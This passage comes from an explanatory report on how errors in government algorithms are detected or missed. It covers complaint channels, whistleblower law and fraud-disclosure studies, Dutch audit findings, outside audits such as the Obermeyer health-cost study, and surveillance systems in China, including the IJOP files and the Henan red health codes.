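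A complaint hotline costs the least per call and can reach people who would never write to an ombudsman. Its usefulness depends on what staff write down. If their form has one box for "disagrees with decision", complaints from a hundred families whom the program confused with other people will look unrelated. The false matches may stand out within weeks if staff note which record each caller disputes. When the operator runs the hotline, its managers can close complaints without investigating them, or let an automated line reject them, as happened to Florence Atieno in Kenya.

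### What complaint numbers mean

Suppose one housing office wrongly refuses 1,000 families a year and 20 percent of them complain, while a second wrongly refuses 5,000 and only 2 percent complain. The second office wrongly refuses five times as many families but receives half as many justified complaints, 100 compared with 200.

People complain when they believe a decision is wrong, know where to go, expect complaining to help and are not afraid of the consequences. Few complaints can therefore mean either that an office makes few errors or that people have no hope of redress. The Reporters' Collective reported that officials in Telangana still refused Bismillah Bee after admitting their error. A neighbour of hers might reasonably decide not to complain.

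Changes in the number of complaints are just as hard to interpret. Complaints may rise because the program got worse, or because a newspaper told people they could win. They may fall because the office fixed a fault, or because it began rejecting every complaint automatically. A sudden rise is still worth investigating, as it was in Michigan, because an office can quickly check whether errors or publicity caused it, but managers can learn much less from a low, steady number.

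A survey can help show whether complaints are few because errors are rare or because people don't complain. Suppose interviewers contact 1,000 randomly chosen people whom the office refused. Eighty think the refusal was wrong, and four of those 80 (5 percent) complained. If the office received 100 such complaints in total, then about 2,000 people (100 ÷ 0.05) probably thought it had wrongly refused them. This estimate is rough because, with only four complainers in the sample, the true share who complained could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 12 percent. Some of the 2,000 would also be mistaken about their rights, and people who are afraid to complain may not trust an interviewer either.

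### Whether lawsuits discourage written records

Lawsuits can also make failures harder to detect. In McGregor's view, fear of liability stops companies from sharing collections of AI incidents. The same fear can stop their staff from putting problems in writing. An engineer who notices that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice might mention it in a meeting but leave it out of the bug tracker.

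One answer is to protect certain reports from use in court or for punishment. In the United States, pilots can report mistakes in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not penalize the pilot, although it may still record the violation. A 2005 US law keeps many hospital safety reports out of malpractice suits. The patient's medical record stays available, so an injured patient can still prove what happened.

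The same division could work for AI. A developer could give a safety body a protected analysis of why its chatbot gave a harmful answer, while courts could still obtain the conversation and the version of the model. If the protection covered the conversations too, companies could hide evidence by putting it in a safety report. Courts can also make it risky for companies to keep no records, by assuming that missing records would have supported the victim.

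This solution needs a safety body that staff trust. Pilots report safety problems to NASA partly because NASA does not regulate them. If the same ministry runs the welfare program, receives the reports and decides on promotions, immunity from lawsuits will not reassure a clerk who fears losing their job.

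## Whistleblowers, state auditors and outside researchers

The clerk in the housing office may learn about the false name matches years before any judge or reporter does. A state auditor can find out by demanding the office's files. A university researcher often can't get the files and has to rely on accounts from the families who were refused.

### What employees know

Employees can see evidence of intent, which outsiders can rarely prove from results alone. If the clerk's manager writes in an email that fixing the matches would cost too much, the email shows that the manager knowingly left the errors in place. Employees also know about undisclosed defects, as Colleen Taylor did at Robodebt and Sandra Palmen did at the Dutch tax authority, years before the public heard of their warnings.

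Staff sometimes notice errors that the victims can't. At Justid, the Dutch agency that keeps criminal records, employees knew that some final verdicts carried the wrong person's name. No AI was involved, but the harm resembles that of a false match. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, Justid had been asking the justice ministry since 2012 what to do about such verdicts. By 2024, at least 867 cases were on a waiting list. In 2025, tips from current and former staff brought four cases to light, and in two of them the authorities had detained the wrong person. People with a wrong criminal record usually discover it only when something goes wrong, such as when they can't get a certificate of good conduct.

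Whistleblowers disclosed only 3 of the 202 AI incidents that Hadan and colleagues examined, or 1 percent. One whistleblower, from a self-driving car company, claimed that the company kept marketing its technology despite known safety problems. The share is low partly because many of the incidents involved fabricated content, and usually no employee knows about a stranger's fake video in advance. But even if all three whistleblowers disclosed other kinds of incident, they would account for only 2.4 percent of the 124 incidents without fabricated content.

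How researchers record disclosures probably matters more. A news story often begins with an unnamed source, and a database then credits the newspaper. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described Lavender, a program that they said the Israeli army used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers told them that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that an internal check of several hundred cases had found it wrong about 10 percent of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. Only insiders could have known about such a check, but a table of disclosers would probably list the case under news media.

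Nobody knows how many of the 49 news disclosures in the sample began with an insider. If a third did, whistleblowers helped expose about 19 of the 202 incidents, or 9 percent. Insiders can also tip off regulators and the police.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

There is better evidence on corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify whose actions first led to its exposure. Of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17 percent. The news media and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of listed companies, 7 percent.

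Even this study may undercount employees. It credits the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing the energy company Enron, although the public remembers the employee Sherron Watkins as the whistleblower. The researchers acknowledge that an employee may have secretly tipped off whoever they recorded as the discloser. Even so, the study's employee share is more than ten times the share of whistleblowers in the AI sample. This gap suggests that the AI sample undercounts whistleblowers, but the two samples cover such different events that it can't show by how much.

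Employees had good reasons to stay quiet. In 45 percent of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower didn't come forward by name. Of those who did, 82 percent alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Such claims are most common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of frauds there, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that a 2002 law's protections against retaliation had any effect. Auditors exposed 6 percent of frauds before a new standard in 2002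 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud, and 24 percent afterwards. The Enron scandal had also made everyone more alert by then, so the standard may not explain the whole increase.

This kind of reward would not help the housing families, because it comes out of money the government recovers, and a wrongful denial saves the government money. A country could pay whistleblowers a fixed sum from public funds, but the ministry that caused the harm might then control the payments.

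In a 2010 summary of the study, Dyck and colleagues noted that no single group had exposed more than 20 percent of the frauds. They warned that reproducing the whole American network abroad is much harder than copying one law or agency.

### Legal protection

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also set up an anonymous channel for internal reports.

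These rules were not written for slow failures. A program that wrongly refuses a few families every week never causes 50 deaths in one incident, and the clerk who uses it doesn't work for a frontier AI company. The clerk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 comes closer to covering the clerk. It protects workers in companies and public bodies who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including data protection and, since August 2026, the AI Act. The clerk could report the false matches as a breach of the duty to keep personal data accurate, either inside the office or directly to an authority. The directive generally protects going to a newspaper only if an earlier report led to no proper action, usually within three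 months, if the public is in imminent danger, or if an official report would be pointless or unsafe. If the office punishes the clerk after a protected report, it has to prove that it had another reason.

Such laws help employees who have already decided to take a risk. Some industries also try to make reporting routine. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that the US aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. It also cites a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added information to another 7 percent. A clerk may find it easier to fill in a monthly form about odd results than to accuse a manager.

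In other countries, speaking out can be a crime. Under China's criminal code, supplying state secrets to foreigners carries five to ten years in prison in ordinary cases and up to life in especially serious ones. The authorities have wide discretion over what counts as a secret, so an employee may have no lawful way to tell the public how a police program selects its targets.

### The Xinjiang files

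Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for investigation. Most of the people affected are Uyghurs or members of other Muslim minorities. Human Rights Watch described the system in 2018 from procurement notices and interviews, and learned more in 2019 by reverse-engineering a police phone app. But outsiders still couldn't tell how many people police had detained because of a flag.

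In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, a set of leaked documents that included classified police bulletins about the IJOP. According to one bulletin, the platform identified more than 24,000 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang during a single week in June 2017. Police sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention, so about two thirds of those flagged were detained. Another bulletin ordered police to investigate about 40,000 users of Zapya, a file-sharing app, one by one.

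In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a list from Aksu prefecture that gives reasons for detaining more than 2,000 people whom the IJOP had flagged. Many had done nothing illegal. Police had detained people for studying the Quran without permission, having contacts abroad or repeatedly switching off their phones.

The Xinjiang Police Files, published in 2022, came from a hacker who broke into police computers in two counties. They contain thousands of photographs of detainees and lists of names. The researcher Adrian Zenz used them to estimate that more than 12 percent of adults from ethnic minorities in one county were in camps or prisons in 2017 and 2018. The BBC reported that police had treated a phone running out of credit as a sign that its owner was avoiding surveillance.

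The Xinjiang Papers, which The New York Times published in November 2019, cover policy more than technology. Their 403 pages include internal speeches by President Xi Jinping and other leaders, and directives on controlling the population. They also describe Wang Yongzhi, a local official whom the authorities prosecuted after he released more than 7,000 detainees on his own initiative.

These files matter for technical monitoring because they show what the operator wanted. Someone who compared the IJOP's flags with the police's own rules might have found few errors, because the rules treated ordinary behaviour as suspicious. The harm came largely from policy, so an accuracy check inside the police would not have identified it as a failure.

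Leaks are also rare, and they come late. The bulletin about June 2017 became public 29 months later and covers one week in part of one region. China's government dismissed the China Cables as fabricated, although several experts judged them authentic. Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur woman in the Netherlands, said she had helped pass on the documents and had received death threats. In December 2019 the Associated Press reported that officials in Xinjiang were destroying records and tightening control over information, which makes another leak less likely.

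### The Netherlands Court of Audit

A state auditor can demand files openly. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) describes how the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's supreme audit institution, began by examining the government's use of algorithms and publishing a method for auditing them. The method covers rule-based programs as well as machine learning. Auditors study documents and interview staff to judge whether each safeguard is effective, partly effective or ineffective, then rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high.

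The court then tested nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet basic requirements (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

| Agency | Use of the algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Deciding whether applicants are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Matching traffic fines to number plates | Passed |
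| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checking benefit payments | Passed |
| Police | Forecasting where and when crime is likely | Failed: no check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Checking whether a foreigner is already registered | Failed: no agreement with the contractor on who was responsible for what |
| Identity data office | Judging the quality of passport photographs | Failed: same problem, and the office could not verify the algorithm's results |
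| Enterprise Agency | Awarding COVID-19 support to businesses | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Tax authority's benefits department | Awarding housing benefit | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assessing state pension applications | Failed: weak IT controls |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. Auditors didn't need to read any code to discover this. But they tested safeguards and did not count wrong decisions, and the published results don't show how many people any of the nine algorithms treated wrongly. For example, the invented housing program could keep an exact list of who has access and still confuse the father with another man.

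The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, has since made algorithms part of its annual audits. A junior minister's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Szabó, 2025), puts the number of algorithms audited at three a year. In the 2026 round the court examined iTrechter, a program that police use to search data from number-plate cameras and other sensors for patterns of suspicious behaviour. When a vehicle fits a pattern, officers decide whether to stop it. The court checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them at least partly. For example, a prosecutor approves each search profile in advance, and no profile may run for more than a year.

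The audit also found that the police had never carried out the privacy assessment the law requires. They did not track what happened after the program flagged a vehicle, so nobody could calculate how often it was right. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026), which answers questions from parliament, adds that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can happen when a profile uses behaviour that is more common in one ethnic group. For about half the profiles the auditors examined, the police hadn't explicitly justified their need for the personal data.

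In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI, and they reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. Its report *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) classes 167 of these as experimental. At three audits a year, the other 266 would take about 89 years. The auditors therefore have to choose which systems to audit, and they can't rely on the organisations to point out the dangerous ones. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of their systems, had an incentive to classify systems as low risk, and had listed only 5 percent in the public register of algorithms.

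A serious error can go undetected for years even in a country with as much oversight as the Netherlands. In February 2026 state inspectors reported that OxRec, a tool the Dutch probation service used to estimate whether people would reoffend, had used swapped formulas since 2018 (DutchNews.nl, 2026). It also relied on old data about Swedish prisoners and left out serious psychological problems. In most cases it underestimated the risk. The probation service suspended the tool. An offender with a favourable score has no reason to complain, and the victim of a later crime is unlikely to suspect a formula, so journalists and courts would have had few complaints to start from. Inspectors could compare the formulas directly.

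### Audit offices with less power

Many audit offices are less independent than the Dutch court. In Sierra Leone, the president suspended the auditor general, Lara Taylor-Pearce, in November 2021, shortly before her office was due to submit its annual report. Three years later, parliament voted to remove her. Other offices can publish freely but have no staff who can test an AI model.

Audit offices without technical staff can still ask many of the questions that the Dutch organisations failed to answer. They can request a list of automated systems, the name of the person responsible for each, and a record of who can change the settings. The Dutch court published its method partly for this purpose. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in the journal of the international association of audit offices, presents the method as practical help for offices that have few guidelines.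 The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have also written a joint guide to auditing machine learning. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, a journal article by van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, who both work for the Dutch court, advises other offices to "just start auditing AI".

Contracts may be the best place for auditors to start, because nearly every audit office has the right to examine public spending. An auditor can check whether the contract allows the government to see the code, keep the data and test the results. Two of the six Dutch failures involved outsourced systems with no clear division of responsibility. A contract that gives the developer exclusive control over the program is a problem an auditor can find without running any tests.

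These questions are also safer for an office under political pressure than asking whether the police target a minority. But because they avoid that issue, a government can fix its access lists and publish a clean audit while the program keeps refusing the same families. Most published audits of government algorithms come from rich democracies, so it is unclear how much an office without political independence could achieve in practice.

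### How outsiders audit a system

Researchers choose an audit design partly based on the access they can get. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues described several designs for online platforms in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). The table applies a slightly different set to the housing program.

| Design | What the researchers need | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | The program and its settings | How it decides that two records belong to one person |
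| Data audit | Scores, input data and later outcomes | How often it is wrong, and for whom |
| Test-case audit | A way to submit invented or selected cases | Whether a common surname raises the score |
| User audit | Applicants who share their letters or results | Which patterns recur among volunteers |
| Interview study | People willing to talk | What kinds of error occur and what they cost a family |

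Outsiders rarely get full access to a system's code. Rotterdam gave reporters from Lighthouse Reports the code for a model that scored welfare recipients for fraud risk, the trained model and, by mistake, its training data. In 2023 the reporters showed that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. The city had stopped using the model in 2021, the same year its audit office warned of possible bias.

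The best-known data audit is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. American hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, rather than predicting illness directly, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

The researchers had the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large hospital, including the algorithm's scores and the patients' actual illnesses. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients were sicker at the same score because less money was spent on them than on white patients with the same illnesses, partly due to their poorer access to care. Correcting the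 disparity would have raised the Black share of patients above the threshold for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Checking the algorithm's accuracy would have missed the bias, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the bias only because they could compare the scores with a different outcome, health. The developer could have made the same comparison. After the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result.

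Researchers can audit a system with test cases, without the operator's records, if anyone can use it. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru gave photographs of 1,270 people to three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender. The programs misclassified 21 to 35 percent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Researchers can't test a welfare office's software this way without the office's permission, and filing invented claims could be a crime.

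Human Rights Watch had no access to data when it investigated Takaful, a cash transfer programme in Jordan that the World Bank helps to finance. Takaful ranks families by estimated poverty and pays those ranked poorest. The ranking uses 57 indicators, including car ownership and water and electricity use, but the government had not published the full list or the weights. For *Automated Neglect* (2023), Human Rights Watch interviewed 70 people and compared their circumstances with the indicators it knew about.

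The interviews showed how the formula could count signs of hardship as signs of wealth. A poor family in a badly insulated home may use more electricity than a better-off family with modern appliances. Another may need an old car to fetch water, even if it can barely afford the fuel. Human Rights Watch could not say how many families the formula had wrongly excluded, because its interviewees were not a random sample. They also didn't know which indicator had decided their case. A household survey could have supplied the rate of wrongful exclusion, as the official survey did for reporters in Kenya.

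Some auditors get full access because the developer hires them. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) summarises the concern that such audits favour problems that are easy to fix. Evidence from outside AI supports this concern. In an experiment with factory inspections in India, auditors reported more truthfully when the factories no longer chose and paid them.

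### How often audits lead to change

There is no reliable figure for the share of AI audits that lead to change. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues reviewed audits by academics, journalists, regulators and others, and concluded that only some had produced the accountability the auditors wanted. As a rough comparison, in the 202 incidents that Hadan and colleagues studied, somebody restricted or abandoned the system in 17 (8 percent), and the developer made corrections or added protections in 20 (10 percent). Most of these incidents did not begin with an audit, and some changes may have come after the reports that the researchers read.

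Publicly naming companies helped in the case of *Gender Shades*. Raji and Buolamwini retested the three programs in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The programs' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen from between 21 and 35 percent to between 2 and 17 percent. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31 and 23 percent for the same group, so general progress in the technology is less likely to explain the improvement alone. But the named companies had customers who could go elsewhere, unlike people who depend on a housing office.

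Evidence from the Netherlands is mixed. After the 2022 audit, the junior minister for digitisation promised immediate action, but the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The police have since stopped using the crime-forecasting system that failed the audit, according to an NL Times headline (2023) that gives no reason. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, writing about their own institution's work, report that agencies greatly improved their privacy records after audits and that the government now uses AI more responsibly. The Dutch privacy regulator was less positive about the government as a whole, writing in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the benefits scandal (DutchNews.nl, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

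Requiring audits by law doesn't guarantee that anyone carries them out. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because employers largely judge for themselves whether it covers their tools. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, reported on the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

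## What governments without a free press learn about their own systems

Rulers who silence reporters and judges still have reasons to want their systems to work. A ministry gains little from a program that sends police after the wrong people or refuses grain to loyal villagers. But the officials who could report such errors often need to look successful, and nobody outside the government is allowed to contradict them. Most of the evidence comes from China, which runs many automated systems and has several official channels for complaints about them. It suggests that the central government learns quickly about some failures, especially those that local officials cause against its wishes, and late or never about others.

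### How bad news gets lost on the way up

Suppose the housing office belongs to a city in a one-party state. The mayor's promotion depends on a score from the provincial leaders, and complaints lower that score. The mayor then has a reason to keep the refused families' complaints from reaching the province.

Chinese officials face incentives of this kind. Leaders at each level of government decide the careers of those one level below, partly by awarding points for set targets. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) describes a 350-point scale that gives 10 points for economic growth, 5 for managing petitions and 30 for clean government. Failing a few crucial targets, such as preventing protests, can block a promotion however good the other scores are.

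Pan and Chen studied emails leaked from the propaganda department of a prefecture, a unit between a county and a province. The department collects online complaints and reports them to the province. The emails contained 643 reports on 3,423 complaints from 2012 to 2014. Some reports went to the province and others stayed inside the prefecture, so the researchers could see what the department held back. Complaints that accused the prefecture's own government of embezzlement, graft or violence were less likely to reach the province than complaints about schools or pollution. The department also protected counties whose leaders had ties to the prefecture's leaders. It seldom falsified information and mostly left it out, which is harder to punish.

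Most of the complaints stayed up on websites that the prefecture could not censor, so provincial officials could have read them directly. Pan and Chen cite an estimate that finding the strikes mentioned in three years of posts on Weibo, a social network, would take 2,080 hours, or about one employee's working year. The workload alone therefore doesn't explain why provinces rely on filtered reports. Provincial leaders may also prefer not to know, so that they can plead ignorance if a scandal breaks.

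The study covers a single prefecture and contains little about software. A report of a wrongful denial caused by bad name matching may resemble a complaint about schools more than an accusation of graft. If so, the department might have passed it on. Reporting it would become more dangerous once the mayor had praised the program or ignored a warning about it.

The central government has tried to bypass local officials with surprise visits, apps for reporting corruption, and pollution monitors that send in their readings automatically. Asking citizens what they think works less well. People who fear punishment pretend to be content, which the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification*, so a refused family may tell an official interviewer that the office treated it fairly. Fear also affects AI training data. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law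 (2026) describes an "authoritarian data problem". When people censor themselves or use coded language, developers have fewer examples of dissent to train on, and censorship software becomes worse at recognising it.

Companies that sell surveillance systems also overstate their products' reliability, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026). A government that has silenced independent testers has little evidence to check those claims against.

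### The arithmetic of false alarms

An accuracy figure can mislead even when nobody has falsified it. A system that searches for dangerous people typically gives each person a risk score and flags everyone above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold helps the police catch more real opponents but also leads them to trouble more innocent people, and raising it does the opposite. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better software cannot remove it.

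In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. If it judges 99 percent of the threats correctly and 99 percent of everyone else, it flags

10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 real threats, and 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 innocent people.

Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat. A system that flagged nobody would miss all ten real threats but still be right about the other 999,990 of the million people, an accuracy of 99.999 percent. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging such a search.

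The first row of the table below shows this example. The other two rows use invented figures to show what happens when the police raise the threshold.

| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Real threats flagged | Real threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 2 | 8 |

Even in the last row, 98 percent of the people flagged are innocent, and the police have missed most of the threats.

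Police may discover that the system missed an opponent when that person turns up at a protest, but they learn of a false alarm only if an officer investigates and records that there was nothing to find. If each check takes a day, the 10,000 alarms in the first row would keep about 45 officers busy for a year. Police who skip the check and detain people because of the flag will have no false alarms on record. A police manager in Xinjiang could have counted every detention that followed an IJOP flag as a success.

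Anastasopoulos and Lian expect public anger to force a correction eventually. They describe a cycle of "threshold whiplash", in which officials tighten control until a backlash makes the government loosen it. Their main example is China's COVID-19 policy. Local officials enforced strict controls for nearly three years, protests spread across the country in November 2022, and the government announced a sweeping relaxation on 7 December. But the protesters were angry about lockdowns in general, and the economy was also under strain. The episode is therefore weak evidence that rulers learn from a system's false alarms, and any such learning took years.

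The claim that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic is also too strong. If a system flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, about half of the people it flagged would be real threats. That false-positive rate is a thousand times lower than the one in the original example. Developers would have to reach it with very few known cases to learn from, while the people they were looking for changed their behaviour to avoid detection. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at finding a particular person the police already want, such as Nikolay Glukhin in Moscow.

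False alarms are a smaller problem in welfare, because fraud is more common than rebellion. Suppose 500 of 10,000 housing applicants are cheating. A system with the same 99 percent accuracy flags 495 of them and 95 honest applicants, so 84 percent of its flags are correct. The 95 honest applicants are unlikely to set off a national protest. If an autocrat's welfare office never hears about them, the reason is more who reports to whom than where the system's threshold is set.

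### The red health codes in Henan

In 2022 people in China needed a *health code* to move around. This phone app showed green, yellow or red according to a person's estimated risk of spreading COVID-19, and a red code barred its holder from public places and transport. Software worked out the colour from data such as location records, but local governments could alter the rules and enter data themselves, as Thornton explains in *Grid Meets Web*. In Henan province, officials used this power to stop a protest, so the failure was deliberate misuse rather than a calculation error.

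In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan stopped thousands of customers from withdrawing their savings. Hundreds of them protested in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in late May and planned to return on 13 June. When depositors arrived and scanned a code to leave the railway station, their health codes turned red. Officials held dozens of them in a guarded quarantine hotel and sent them home by train the next day.

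The depositors worked out what was happening by testing the health codes. One shared a photograph of a Zhengzhou code in a chat group. Qiu, a teacher in another province who had not travelled to Henan, scanned the photograph and his health code turned red. When he scanned it with his wife's phone, hers came back green, according to CNN's Nectar Gan in *China's bank run victims planned to protest*. Only the person differed between the two scans, which suggested that somebody had a list of depositors. Staff on the city's hotline told Qiu there was a database error, but official data showed no COVID-19 risk areas anywhere in Henan at the time, as Chang and Luo (2022) reported in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*.

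One depositor's story later disappeared from the messaging app WeChat, according to AP's *Residents say China used health tracker for crowd control* (2022), but national media took up the case. A social media account run by the Communist Party's main newspaper called for strict accountability. By the evening of Tuesday 14 June, some depositors' codes had turned green again. The state-run Global Times reported that Henan's discipline commission, which investigates officials, had received many complaints. Zhengzhou's commission opened an investigation that Friday.

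The commission announced its findings on 22 June. Officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 446 in Henan and 871 elsewhere. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* lists the penalties. Feng Xianbin, a senior official in the city's epidemic command centre, lost his Party and government posts. His deputy, Zhang Linlin, received a serious warning and a demotion, and the three people who carried out their order received demerits. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* pointed out that the commission did not explain in its announcement how the officials had obtained the banks' customer data.

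The earliest red code in Sixth Tone's account dates from 11 June, so detection took about three days, compared with 17 months for Robodebt. A wrong red code was easier to notice because it stopped a healthy person at a station exit, while a Robodebt letter looked like an ordinary calculation. The depositors were also already in touch with one another. The shorter delay therefore does not mean that China's channels work better than Australia's.

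Depositors' codes turned red again on 7 and 8 July, after the punishments, just as about 400 of them were planning to go to Zhengzhou. One woman's code turned green within minutes of her call to the city hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). The city's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an upgrade. That may have been true, but depositors could not see the records that could have confirmed it. When several thousand people protested in Zhengzhou that month, police and men in white shirts beat many of them, Thornton writes.

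### Why some autocrats allow critical reporting

The media had room to criticise the red codes partly because suspicion fell on local officials. Some economists and political scientists argue that autocrats permit such criticism on purpose. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin reason that free media give a dictator the independent information needed to make officials do their jobs, but also help citizens organise against the regime. A dictator with plenty of oil money can tolerate poor administration, so has less reason to take that risk. Consistent with this, their data from many countries show that media were less free where oil was plentiful, especially in non-democracies.

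*China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2014) uses a mathematical model to show how a regime might allow some reporting without endangering itself. The government lets journalists investigate local officials, but adjusts the amount of reporting to the level of social tension. In a simplified version, censors stop negative stories after 20 of a country's 100 towns have appeared in the news. If 15 towns have a scandal, newspapers report all 15 and the government can punish every official involved. If 25 towns have one, newspapers report 20 of them, or 80 percent. If 80 towns have one, newspapers still report 20, which is only 25 percent, so any single scandal is least likely to be reported when scandals are most common. Readers can't tell whether the true number is 25 or 80, which makes a national uprising less likely, but a government that relied on the newspapers couldn't tell either.

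The targets that journalists are allowed to investigate tend to be minor. Lingua Sinica, which covers Chinese-language media, describes an exposé by the newspaper Southern Weekly about officials in one town who gambled and ran up restaurant bills of nearly 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) in a year. County inspectors had already cited the town for drinking at work meals. A newspaper allowed to report this kind of local misconduct won't necessarily be free to report on a ministry's software. In the Henan case, the prominent commentator Hu Xijin objected that misuse of the codes would weaken public support for epidemic controls, but he did not question the controls themselves.

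### Petitions, filings and incident reports

People in China can also complain without going through a reporter, either in person at a Bureau of Letters and Visits or through hotlines, websites and apps. In a field experiment, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, sent online requests to 2,103 county governments. About a third of the counties responded to an ordinary request, and more did if the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials. The housing family could threaten to write to the province, but hardly to stage a protest on its own.

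China's central government also collects information about algorithms from the companies that run them. In 2026 China had no single AI law and regulated particular technologies through separate measures, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Since March 2022, companies have had to enter a recommendation algorithm in a national registry if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They list the data sets they use and assess the algorithm's security themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2022) concluded from the registry's user manual that the filings do not appear to give the government direct access to the code. Generative AI services with similar influence need a separate filing, and 796 had completed it by 28 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

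The algorithm rules apply to services that push online information to users, such as video feeds, search rankings and shopping recommendations, according to a law firm's guide by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. A fraud score that a housing office uses internally appears to fall outside them, so the regulator could have no file on how the office chooses which families to refuse.

China's incident reporting rules, in force since November 2025, come closer to covering the housing office because they also bind state bodies that operate computer networks, as Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* explains. An incident must harm networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, according to DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (2025). The harm must also be large. Morgan Lewis' *China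 issues new cybersecurity incident reporting framework* (2025) gives the example of a leak of more than a million people's personal information, which an operator must report within four hours. The housing office would have to report hackers stealing that many files, but it would probably never have to report that its program had confused two men with the same name for six years, because the network would be working normally.

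### Which failures reach the centre

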